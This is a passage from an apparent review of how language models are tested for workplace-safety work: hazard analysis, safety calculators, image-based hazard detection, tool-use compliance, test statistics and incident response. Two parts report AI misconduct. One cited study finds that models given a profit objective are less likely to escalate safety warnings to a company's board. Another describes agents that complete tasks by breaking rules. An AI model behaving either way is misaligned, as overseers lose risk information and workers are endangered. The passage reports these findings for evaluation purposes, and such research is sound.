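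Lee and colleagues also found that the models heavily favoured procedural safeguards, which rank low in the hierarchy of controls. An engineer who accepted such a worksheet could end up relying on written instructions where the plant needed a relief valve. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, so most of the expense would be the time experts spent sorting good rows from bad.

The share of valid scenarios measures false alarms but not misses. A worksheet could be 90% valid and still omit the one sequence that leads to an explosion. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) took a more useful approach to judging the output. It used multi-step prompts and worked examples to analyse a portable water production system, and asked experts on the system to assess coverage, accuracy and usefulness. It presents the model as help with the early stages of a study that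 people then carry out.

Analysts use other methods to look for accidents in which no single part fails. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they examine the instructions that pass between people and machines, and consider what happens if one is missing, wrong, early or late. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they examine how normal variations in everyday work can combine into something dangerous. At the trench, people could end up working in floodwater if the night crew switched off a pump as planned, it rained, and the morning notes reached the competent person an hour late, even though none of these events is unusual.

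*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on both kinds of analysis without human help. ChatGPT gave fuller answers and kept more closely to the requested format, but neither model applied systems thinking, and both failed to build on their own earlier answers. Failing to build on earlier answers is especially damaging in STPA, where each stage uses the results of the one before. An analyst has to list the instructions before asking how each could go wrong, so if a model drops some of them, its final table will look complete but omit the accidents they could cause.

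### Calculators that run and give the wrong answer

A foreman who needs to calculate a scaffold load or fall clearance can ask a chatbot to write a program for it. People call this vibe coding when the user describes the software in ordinary language and doesn't read the code. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) tested how three models write such safety calculators. Each model received the same 150 requests, written in the style of a safety manager, a foreman or a construction worker, and together they produced 450 programs.

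| Model | Programs that ran, of 150 | Wrong among those that ran | Correct, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 36 (35.3%) | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 80 (56.3%) | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 58 (41.4%) | 82 |
| All three | 384 (85.3%) | 174 (45.3%) | 210 |

The 174 programs that ran but broke OSHA's rules are silent failures, meaning wrong outputs that look normal. Unlike a crash, they give the user no sign of error. One of Uddin's examples is a calculator that uses a safety factor of 2 for a scaffold where OSHA requires 4, so it would approve twice the permitted load.

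Of the three models, GPT-4o-mini wrote code that ran most often but was correct least often, so a foreman who judged them by whether their programs ran would have ranked the least accurate one first. Nearly a third of all the programs gave no clear verdict of safe or unsafe, leaving the user to interpret the number each produced.

The test's design limits how far these figures apply. All three models were small, fast versions, which Uddin chose because workers are likely to find them in free apps. The instructions also told the models to "hardcode realistic test variables for any missing information" and forbade the programs to ask the user for anything, so the programs could not include the boxes for soil type and depth that a normal calculator has.

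That instruction undermines another of the paper's findings, that the models invented missing values in 64.7% of the programs for the safety manager and 87.3% of those for the worker. The worker's requests left out figures by design, and the models filled the gaps as instructed. The published scoring guide and the accompanying text also give "true" and "false" opposite meanings for this measure. The rate of wrong safety logic is more informative, because an instruction to fill in a missing depth doesn't explain a wrong safety factor.

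Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the programs. Two software developers independently graded 90 of them, and the three sets of grades agreed closely. But the developers were experts in software, so their agreement is weaker evidence about whether a program had applied the excavation standard correctly.

Uddin recommends keeping the formulas in fixed code that experts have checked, and using the language model only to turn a person's description into inputs. This would prevent the error in the safety factor, but the model could still pass on yesterday's soil type.

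### A worker and an excavator in the same picture

Cameras could supply some of the facts that a written description leaves out, and models that accept images can look for hazards that nobody has mentioned. The common complaint about these models is that they raise false alarms. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, investigated why, using 355 pairs of construction scenes. Each pair shows the same excavator and worker, with the worker close to the machine in one picture and well clear of it in the other.

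The study tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen called 74% of the safe scenes hazardous, and InternVL called all of them hazardous. A model that flags every picture of a worker and an excavator will not miss a dangerous one, so InternVL would get a perfect score on a test that counted only misses.

The models had information about distance, but it had too little influence on their answers. Zhou trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these could tell near scenes from far ones fairly well. Qwen also gave the near scene a higher hazard score than its far twin in 79% of pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%.

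Zhou expresses this with a simple equation for the model's hazard score:

S = b + Δr + ε

The model answers "hazard" when S is above zero. The variable r is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if the worker is far away, so b is the average score of the far scenes and Δ is the average increase when the worker is near. The term ε covers the remaining variation between pictures. If b is 3 and Δ is 2, a far scene scores about 3 and a near scene about 5. The model ranks them correctly but reports a hazard in both because b is too high.

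Much of that high starting point comes from the worker's presence. When Zhou removed the worker from the pictures, Qwen reported a hazard in only 11% of them. In the two models, a worker's presence affected the score 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as the worker's distance did. The models had apparently learned to associate workers and excavators appearing together with danger. Though reasonable as general safety advice, that association is a poor guide on a site where workers and excavators share the ground all day.

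The best correction made Qwen's answer depend more directly on its own internal record of the distance. The share of safe scenes it correctly left unflagged rose from 36% to 58%, and it caught the same share of dangerous scenes as before. It still raised a false alarm in about four out of ten safe scenes.

Larger models may do better, but the studies Zhou reviews suggest that the problem isn't limited to these two models. In one study, general-purpose models flagged more rule violations in construction photographs than experts did. In another, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, judged whether scenes were safe with 53% accuracy, which is close to guessing.

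### Rules that the request leaves out

When a model acts through software instead of writing a list, it has to notice a hazard and respond to it at the right moment. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiSafetyBench, which tests this with 240 tasks in online banking, remote healthcare and smart homes. None of the tasks concerns workplace safety, but like permits and isolation procedures, they require certain checks before certain actions.

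In each task, the model writes a program that uses a set of software tools to carry out a user's request. A request might be to create a user and grant them access, with no mention of verifying the user first. The request doesn't state the rules, but the model receives the full text of the regulations. Each rule either forbids an action until a check has succeeded or requires a later action after a particular event. Software then runs the program and tests whether it reached the right result and obeyed every rule.

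The wording of the request made a large difference. For smart homes, GPT-5 succeeded on 30 of 40 tasks (75%) when the request listed the steps, and on about 11 of 40 (28%) when it gave only the goal. In banking, where the model had to keep track of 4 safety-related tools instead of 10, GPT-5 was nearly perfect.

The 28% counts only programs that finished the job without breaking a rule, so GPT-5's other 72% may include programs that obeyed every rule but didn't finish. Song and colleagues separate these from "unsafe success", in which the program completes the job by breaking a rule. They report that unsafe successes by Gemini Pro in healthcare rose significantly when the request gave only a goal. Unsafe successes are the hardest failures for a supervisor to notice because the job is done.

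The test also checks only the order of actions. A program that checks the pressure before opening a valve would pass such a test even if it accepted a dangerous pressure. A workplace version would need to test both the order of actions and whether the program recognizes a dangerous pressure. It would also need requests like "get line 3 running again", since people in a hurry tend to state only the goal.

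### Have newer models overtaken these results?

In all of these tasks the answer includes only what the model generates, so the reader can't tell from it whether a missing hazard was overlooked or doesn't exist. That will still be true of newer models, though they may well overlook hazards at a different rate. The calculator results are probably the most dated, because models have become much better at writing code and Uddin chose small ones. The HAZOP figures come from GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which their developers have since replaced. GPT-5 also has successors, which may be better at including rules from a long document in a plan.

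*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on hazard lists. It tested more than 30 models on 164 laboratory tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras. The models answered multiple-choice questions and "semi-open" ones, in which they had to identify unsafe factors, such as a problem with an object in view, and hazard patterns, which are the ways those factors could cause harm. They then had to plan a safe course of action. The table shows results for GPT-4o, two models from late 2025 and the human baseline.

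| | Multiple choice | Semi-open, overall | Hazard patterns: precision | Hazard patterns: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 27.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 26.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 36.4% | 52.2% |
| People | 92.0% | 87.3% | 87.8% | 89.6% |

GPT-5.2 beat GPT-4o by only about three points on multiple choice but by 12 points on the semi-open questions, so a buyer who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have missed most of the progress. Still, only half of GPT-5.2's action plans passed, compared with 85.4% of those that people wrote. GPT-5.2 may even have had a slight advantage, because the researchers used it to generate many of the tasks.

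The last two columns show that the improvement came from naming more hazards. GPT-5.2 found 61% of the hazard patterns in the answer key, more than twice GPT-4o's share, but only about a quarter of the patterns it named were in the key, which is no better than GPT-4o. To double its recall at the same precision, it had to name roughly twice as many patterns. Sun and colleagues used only 12 categories of hazard pattern, so naming more of them is an easy way to find more of the right ones.

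Some of the extra hazards may have been real but overlooked by the annotators, and in a laboratory a false alarm is usually better than a missed hazard. But on a test like LabSafety Bench, which counts only the points covered, GPT-5.2's longer lists would have looked only like an improvement. A safety department comparing a new model with its old one should count the items on both lists and have someone who knows the job mark which are real.

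## How much reliability can a test score prove?

Suppose the contractor tests a model on a large set of questions and it gets 90% of them right. That score describes those questions, but the contractor wants to know how often the model will be wrong about the trenches its crews open next year. Estimating that from the score takes several steps, and the first few are ordinary statistics.

### The margin of error around 90%

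Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that someone could have asked. A different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from sample to sample. When every answer is either right or wrong, it is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score and n is the number of questions. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score will contain the model's average over the larger set about 95% of the time. For 90% on 1,020 questions, the size of HSE-Bench, that gives a margin of about ±1.8 percentage points.

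The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but HSE-Bench asks four about each scenario, and a model that misunderstands a scenario may get several of them wrong. If it always got all four right or all four wrong, the 1,020 questions would provide no more information than 255, and the margin would be about ±3.7 points. The real margin is probably between that and the formula's result. Miller shows how to calculate it from the individual answers. When he did so for Anthropic models on three popular tests, the standard errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as those calculated by assuming independence.

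Margins of error matter more when a buyer compares models. On the combined HSE-Bench questions, DeepSeek-R1 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.36 percentage points, a lead of about one question if each of the 255 scenarios supplied one combined question. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 6.8 points, but if the two scores came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be ±8.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

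But both models answered the same questions, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the margin would shrink to ±5.8 points and the lead would exceed it. The published averages don't show the correlation, so a buyer should ask for each model's individual answers.

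A model's score also varies from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing test results, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Testers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score. This gives a better estimate of the model's average performance, but a foreman will usually ask once and act on whichever answer he gets.

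### What a perfect score leaves open

If the model had answered all 1,020 questions correctly, the formula above would give a margin of zero. That can't be right, so a perfect score needs a different calculation.

Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of cases, independently of one another. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

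(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If nothing goes wrong in n cases, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without deaths or complications.

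If a model answers all 1,020 test questions correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 0.3%. A contractor that runs 10,000 assessments a year could therefore still get about 30 wrong ones. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 representative cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

The rule gives an upper limit, so it can mislead people who use it as a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that such cautious limits may backfire in later calculations, and that it is better to use everything already known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits compounds the pessimism. A company that adds up a 0.3% limit for each of five kinds of assessment gets 1.5%, although all five rates are very unlikely to be at their limits together.

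Prior knowledge can only partly make up for limited testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) works out what an observer should believe about a program that has run for some time without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about its reliability, there is an even chance that it will fail before it has run for the same length of time again. On similar reasoning, a model that has answered 1,020 questions correctly has roughly an even chance of answering the next 1,020 correctly too. An observer with good prior reasons for confidence can expect better odds. But in one of the paper's examples, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and tests for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million hours before testing begins.

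### How far testing can go

The classic argument about the limits of testing comes from aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a control system that is allowed to fail in at most one out of a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy of the system would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

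A model that gives advice about trenches rarely needs that level of reliability. How much it needs depends on what else protects the crew, and engineers can design a workplace so that no single program has to be almost perfect. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidance of the time that took this approach. Plant designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms.

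Other writers later cited Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit of about this size. In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the two denied setting one and said the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in every case.

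Language models have one advantage over flight controls in testing. Butler and Finelli note that testers can establish very high reliability for a system that people use rarely but can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. A foreman may ask a model about a trench only once each morning, but a computer can send it thousands of similar questions overnight.

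But someone also has to work out the right answers, and Butler and Finelli point out that this usually takes much longer than running the test. If a competent person needed ten minutes to settle each of 30,000 cases, the answer key would take 5,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that computing had become cheap enough for very long tests, so the limit was increasingly whether anyone could trust the test equipment and the answer key.

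### Why most alarms can be false

A compliance assessment can go wrong by missing a violation or by raising a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the model reports, and specificity is the share of acceptable situations in which it raises no alarm. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and makes 10,000 assessments, of which 2% involve a serious violation.

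| | Serious violation | No serious violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alarm | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Model raises no alarm | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model catches 180 of the 200 serious violations and misses 20. It also raises false alarms in 980 of the 9,800 acceptable situations. Only 15.5% of its 1,160 alarms are right, because acceptable situations outnumber violations by 49 to 1 and even a 10% error rate among them produces many false alarms. The model is right in 90% of all assessments, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 98% of them and would miss all 200 violations.

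Test designers often include a higher proportion of violations than a real site would have, to cover them properly. If half the cases in the test were violations, 90% of this model's alarms would be right. On the contractor's own sites, the same model's alarms would be right only 15.5% of the time.

Which improvement would help the contractor more depends on whether false alarms or missed violations are the bigger problem. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 98 and make about 65% of alarms correct, but the model would still miss 20 violations. If sensitivity rose to 99% instead, the model would miss only 2 violations, but about five out of six alarms would still be false.

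The small number of violations also makes it hard to measure how many the model misses. A representative sample of 1,020 cases would contain only about 20. If the model caught 18 of 20, its true sensitivity could be roughly 68% to 99%. To support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 violation in 100, the model would have to catch all of about 300 violations. If 2% of cases are violations, the contractor would need about 15,000 ordinary cases to find that many. It could reach 300 sooner by deliberately collecting violations, provided that they resemble the ones its crews commit.

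The 90% from HSE-Bench cannot go in this table because accuracy on multiple-choice questions is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity. A vendor who offers a single accuracy figure for compliance checks should be able to say how many violations the test contained and how many the model caught.

### Equal scores, different errors

Suppose two models assess the same 1,000 cases and each makes 50 errors. All of Model A's errors concern missing dates and signatures on inspection forms. Model B makes 45 errors of that kind and also approves five trenches for entry even though water is seeping through their walls. Both models score 95%, but Model B is less safe because five of its errors could send workers into a trench that may collapse.

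The usual remedy is to weight errors by severity. If a model loses 1 point for a paperwork error and w points for wrongly clearing a trench, Model A loses 50 points and Model B loses 45 + 5w. Any w above 1 favours Model A, so disagreement over whether w should be 100 or 10,000 would not change the ranking here.

The method also helps when the scores differ. If Model A had made 60 paperwork errors, it would have scored 94%, one point below Model B, but it would still be the better choice for anyone who thinks wrongly clearing a trench is more than three times as bad as overlooking a signature. Working out this break-even weight is often easier than agreeing on an exact one.

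Serious errors are rare, however, so weighting them makes the result depend on a handful of cases. If the two models were equally likely to make serious errors, there would still be about a one in 32 chance that all five came from Model B. Model A made no serious errors, but by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini recommend looking specifically for dangerous failures instead of for every error. For this contractor, another 300 cases in which a wrong answer could bury someone would be more useful than another 1,000 about forms.

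### What a larger test cannot repair

These calculations assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the model will meet and that the answer key is right. If either assumption is false, a larger test narrows the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of construct validity in 445 language model benchmark articles from leading conferences, warns that when it is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". For example, a test that is supposed to measure whether a model can judge if a trench is safe might measure only whether the model can read the excavation standard.

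Even well-designed test questions may not represent the site where a model will be used. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on its environment and can differ greatly from one site to another. In 1993 they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. A contractor can make a test more representative by taking cases from its own records, though these include only the situations that someone wrote down.

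Errors in the answer key also limit what a score can prove. If 5% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model with a measured score of 90% could actually be right on 85% to 95% of the questions. The problem is much worse when failures are rare. Even if only 1 answer in 1,000 were wrong, the key for a test of 30,000 cases would contain 30 errors, and a flawless model would appear to fail 30 times. A model that made the same mistakes as the key would appear to pass, which is a real possibility when another language model helped write the key, as GPT-4o did for HSE-Bench.

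Wang and colleagues published HSE-Bench on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, so developers may also have trained later models on its questions, deliberately or not. If a model had memorised a fifth of the questions and got 80% of the others right, it would score 84%.

In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, announced a testing programme that keeps its data from developers so that models cannot memorise the answers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The first tasks involve analysing images in three fields, including public safety (Defense One, 2026). Secret questions may still not represent conditions on a building site.

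A model can also fail because a fact never reaches it, such as seepage that the notes from a trench leave out. A test made up of complete descriptions cannot reveal this failure, however many it contains. To find it, the contractor would have to give the model real notes, gaps included, and compare its answers with what a competent person found at the trench.

Test results also go out of date. Legislators amend rules, and vendors replace models. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing one. A good record with earlier versions helps less than people might expect. If n earlier versions have all met a requirement and there is no other information, their formula for the chance that the next one will meet it too is

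(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, after ten successful versions the chance that the eleventh also succeeds is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that it falls short. A developer who changes little between versions can reasonably claim better odds, but would need evidence that the changes were small.

If 200 sites use the same model and it misreads a rule about soil types, it may make the same mistake at all 200. Two hundred inspectors would also make mistakes, but probably not all the same one in the same week, even if their average error rate were identical to the model's. Shared errors also weaken the evidence from a large trial, because 200 sites in similar conditions provide much less information than 200 independent cases.

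Adding a second model as a check helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. If two models each miss 10% of violations, both will miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. If the notes on a trench leave out the seepage, the case is hard for every model, so a company that wants to rely on a second model has to measure how often both miss the same violation.

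### What a low score establishes

A test can also make a system look worse than it is. The models tested on HSE-Bench dated from early 2025 or before and had no search engine, and a better prompt alone raised the scores of two of them. A current model given the regulations might score considerably higher. That is a reason to run the test again, but until someone does, the newer system has no score, and a vendor can't show that it is reliable by pointing out that the old test was unfair.

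A low score shows that a particular version of a model, set up in a particular way, failed on particular questions. If the questions are representative and the answer key is right, a small number of cases can be enough to reject a claim that the system is ready. Suppose a vendor claims that its model is right 99% of the time. If that were true, the chance of three or more errors in 20 representative cases would be about 1 in 1,000, so a contractor that saw three would have good reason to reject the claim. Supporting the claim would take about 300 correct answers in a row.

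The vendor may reply with a new version that handles all three failed cases. The contractor should keep those cases in its test set, since later changes could bring the errors back. But the vendor has now seen them and may have fixed only those three, so they are no longer a fair sample. The contractor needs to test the new version on 300 fresh cases.

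## Which incident-response decisions does compliance testing leave out?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HSE-Bench mainly covers compliance assessment and leaves other critical stages, such as incident response, "underexplored". The gap is easy to miss because several of their published examples are about accidents. In one, a chemical leak at a Sydney warehouse has injured an employee, and an internal review has traced the leak to inconsistent labelling and storage. The model has to pick the main legal issue after the leak is over. During the leak, a supervisor outside the warehouse would have had to decide whether to send someone in for the injured employee, possibly without knowing which chemical had leaked or why.

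The certification questions that Sammour and colleagues used included emergency response, one of the models' two weakest areas, but the questions supplied the facts. A real incident requires a series of decisions, from noticing the danger to restarting work, and the facts arrive late or not at all.

### Recognising that something is wrong

Suppose the crew went back into the trench after the rain, with the walls still at 45 degrees even though water was seeping from the soil. At ten o'clock a few shovelfuls of earth slide down one wall. The foreman has perhaps a minute to decide whether this is ordinary crumbling or the start of a collapse, based on the size of the slide, the look of the wall above it and whatever the crew heard. A test question on the rule might be whether workers must leave when there are signs of a possible cave-in, and most models would probably answer it correctly. But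 a model can answer it without deciding whether the slide is such a sign, which is the part the foreman finds difficult.

Few trenches have instruments that could report such a movement to a model, but chemical plants have plenty, so a control room is a more natural place to try this. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) explains why the difficult cases there still fall to people. Automatic controls handle normal operation, and separate safety systems shut the plant down as a last resort. When a problem falls between those two, operators have to work out what has gone wrong and act. They can't stop everything at the first alarm, because the plant would lose production and have to go through a shutdown and a restart. The paper cites an assessment that process control is the least mature use of language models in process engineering.

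*OperAItor* (2026), which proposes a system of language model agents for handling faults in chemical processes, says that such agents can still blame the wrong fault, choose an unsuitable action, or choose an action that the controls can carry out but that is undesirable in the plant's current state. The last of these errors is the furthest from what compliance questions test. For example, opening a valve may be permitted, possible and usually right, but wrong at a given moment because of the pressure behind it. The paper therefore argues that testers must also check how the process behaves after the intervention.

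In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), GPT-4o received measurements from a laboratory reactor testbed and a simulation's predicted values. It flagged inconsistent sensor readings, such as negative flow rates, and recommended adjusting in 5% steps with 30-second pauses. This result is encouraging, but it is one success in one trial. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 95%.

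### Getting people out

When a ten-foot length of trench wall collapses and buries a pipelayer to the chest, with two other workers further along the trench, the foreman has seconds to order them out, stop the excavator and move everyone back from the edge, without knowing whether the rest of the wall will hold. A rule question can test whether a model knows that the two workers must leave, but not whether it can tell which way out is still safe. It also doesn't penalise a correct answer that comes after four paragraphs of explanation.

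More evidence exists on emergency advice for chemical releases. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested six models, all since superseded, on material from the Emergency Response Guidebook, a 400-page manual that links hazardous chemicals to instructions for emergency crews. Each model gave recommendations for 100 chemicals on six topics, including public safety, protective clothing and first aid. GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers with the guidebook and marked them wrong, partly right or perfect. GPT-4o scored highest on this task, with 52.7%, and on 865 multiple-choice questions from hazardous-materials quizzes, with 63.9%.

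When the guidebook's answer included a number, such as an evacuation distance of 330 feet, the models gave a number of the right kind in only 20% of cases. Advice like "keep people well back" is sensible, but without a distance it doesn't help the police decide which streets to close.

For the answers that did include a number, Surana and colleagues calculated the relative error:

error = |correct value − model's value| / correct value

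GPT-4o's average error was 2.0, the lowest of the six. The researchers call this measure "cautiousness", but it can give a dangerous error a lower score than an inconvenient one. A model that tripled a 330-foot distance would have an error of 2, while one that set the distance at zero would have an error of 1. Since an underestimate can't have an error greater than 1, GPT-4o's average shows that some of its numbers were too high. It doesn't show how many were too low, which an emergency crew would want to know first.

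The models answered from memory. A system that could search the guidebook would probably supply many of the missing numbers, but it would first need to identify the chemical. GPT-4o was right 68.0% of the time when it translated between common names and other identifiers, such as the UN numbers that responders look up. An ordinary lookup table would do this better.

Length was another problem. Surana and colleagues read 20 of GPT-4o's recommendations and found that it often went beyond the question, for example by adding advice on protective equipment when they had asked only about fire and explosion. Someone reading on a phone beside a leaking tanker would have to search through the extra advice for the relevant line.

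### Rescue and medical aid

The pipelayer is conscious, but the soil is pressing on his chest and he may have only minutes. His colleagues want to jump in and dig. The remaining walls are no safer than before, and the soil above the gap may have lost its support, so a second slide could bury his colleagues too. Digging with the excavator could injure him or bring down more of the wall. The foreman has to keep untrained people out, call the emergency services and tell them how many people are buried, whether water is rising and anything else they need to know. Trained rescuers can then support the walls before they go in.

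A compliance test can check whether a model knows if a worker may enter an unprotected trench. On site, workers may have to follow the same rule while they hear a trapped friend calling. A model could help by giving a short, firm instruction to stay out, but it could also do harm by answering a question literally. If a worker types "how do I dig out a man buried to his chest", a clear list of digging steps may be the most dangerous reply. A useful test would send that message and check whether the first sentence of the reply tells people to stay out of the trench.

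Surana and colleagues tested first aid as one of six topics, but their overall score combines all six, and the first-aid advice concerns exposure to chemicals. The results provide no evidence about how a model would answer the worker at the trench.

### Eight hours or twenty-four

Notifying the authorities looks more like a rule question than any other stage. Under 29 CFR 1904.39, an employer must report a work-related death to OSHA within 8 hours, and an in-patient hospitalisation, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. A model can easily recall these deadlines, but the company learns over hours or weeks which one applies.

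| What happens to the pipelayer | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| The hospital admits him for treatment that afternoon | Report within 24 hours |
| The hospital keeps him only for observation or tests | Nothing, unless another condition applies |
| The hospital admits him three days later | Nothing, because only admissions within 24 hours of the accident count |
| He dies two weeks later | Report within 8 hours, because deaths within 30 days of the accident count |

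If the company doesn't learn of the death or admission immediately, the reporting period starts when the employer or its agent hears of it. It may therefore start when a supervisor takes a call from the family on Friday evening, even if the safety manager doesn't hear until Monday. A test question would give all of these facts in its first two lines, whereas a model in use would have to ask repeatedly about the patient's status and recognise when the answer changes the employer's duty to report.

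The closest evidence comes from the quizzes in Surana and colleagues' test. The models averaged 62.6% on incident management and reporting, compared with 75.6% on hazard communication and workplace safety. The quizzes measure what a model knows about reporting, so a model could do well on them and still miss a deadline when the time limit had already started.

### Whether bad news reaches the board

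Many warnings don't have to be reported to a regulator, so someone inside the company must decide whether to escalate them. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how a company's stated objective affects that decision. Eight models from 2025 played a financial assistant that reported to the finance chief and board of a fictional cleaning-products manufacturer. In each trial, the model read one of three documents and recommended whether to tell the board about it.

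One document showed safety incidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. A second listed twelve near misses, seven of them on a shift that worked only 20% of the hours and had one supervisor for every 19 workers. The third concerned the hazard classification of a bathroom cleaner. Each included a reassuring explanation from a company expert. The plant's safety manager, for example, attributed the near misses to a strong reporting culture on that shift.

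In 3,600 trials, So ran every combination 50 times under three sets of instructions. The first set gave no objective. The second made profitability the "primary objective" and told the models neither to escalate routine matters nor to miss serious risks. The third added the costs of both mistakes.

| Instructions | Recommended telling the board | Change in accepting the reassurance |
|---|---|---|
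| No objective | 74.4% | – |
| Profit objective | 60.5% | +6.8 points |
| Profit objective with costs spelled out | 66.0% | +5.4 points |

On the near-miss report alone, escalation fell by 10.5 points. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of runs, so they had not overlooked the danger. They also rated the same facts as less severe when they had a profit objective.

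The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini became more than 15 points more likely to accept the reassuring explanation, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely changed. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned at greater length.

A lower escalation rate isn't necessarily worse, because So deliberately chose borderline documents. The paper also describes one of them inconsistently. In the main text, the safety coordinator says the rising incidents are below OSHA's recording thresholds, but in the appendix they are recordable and one short of the company's threshold of five for telling the board. If the models read the second version, not escalating is easier to defend. For clear dangers, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, So reports that every model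 escalated whatever its objective.

It is also unclear how much of the drop in escalation came from the profit objective, because the same instruction warned against escalating routine matters. In a further 3,240 trials of four models without that warning, the profit objective still made them 8.3 points more likely to accept the reassurance, while a safety objective had almost no effect. But the published comparison doesn't cover escalation to the board. An objective of "reasonable diligence" produced a 6.1-point shift that narrowly missed statistical significance, so the cause may be broader than profit. A company should test a model with the exact instructions it will use, because one sentence about business goals can change which near misses a manager hears about.

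### Preserving the scene

By early afternoon, firefighters have freed the pipelayer. They moved soil, cut into the wall and pumped out water, which disturbed evidence an investigator would have liked to see intact. The site manager has a few hours to decide what to fence off and record before more rain or repair work changes it. She doesn't yet know the cause, so she has to guess what will matter. It could be the angle of the walls, the soil, the position of the excavator or the switch on the pump. If a model advised on the trench that morning, its version, its instructions, the notes it received and its reply are also evidence.

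A rule question can test whether a model knows that people should leave an accident scene alone. Thinking of the pump switch is closer to listing hazards without being given answer options, a task on which models in earlier tests left out a good deal. Studies of accident investigation don't show whether models would do better here, because they give the model a file that someone else has assembled.

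### Finding the cause, or admitting that nobody has

An investigator has weeks or months and far more information than the foreman had. The investigator mainly decides which explanation the evidence supports and whether that evidence is strong enough to close the case. HSE-Bench doesn't test either decision in this form, because each of its questions has a correct option and the models could not ask for another witness statement.

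In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) built a test around the second decision. They turned official investigations of transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects into files of evidence, with the conclusions removed. A model saw a few items and a list of neutral titles, requested more over up to 15 turns, and then either closed the case with a cause or left it open and named what was missing. In 41 of the 64 main test cases, the official investigators had not determined the cause.

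The researchers also took 23 cases that should be closed and removed the evidence the conclusion rested on. In a comparison version of each case, they instead removed the same number of other items. A careful investigator should still close the comparison cases, but not the ones missing the key evidence.

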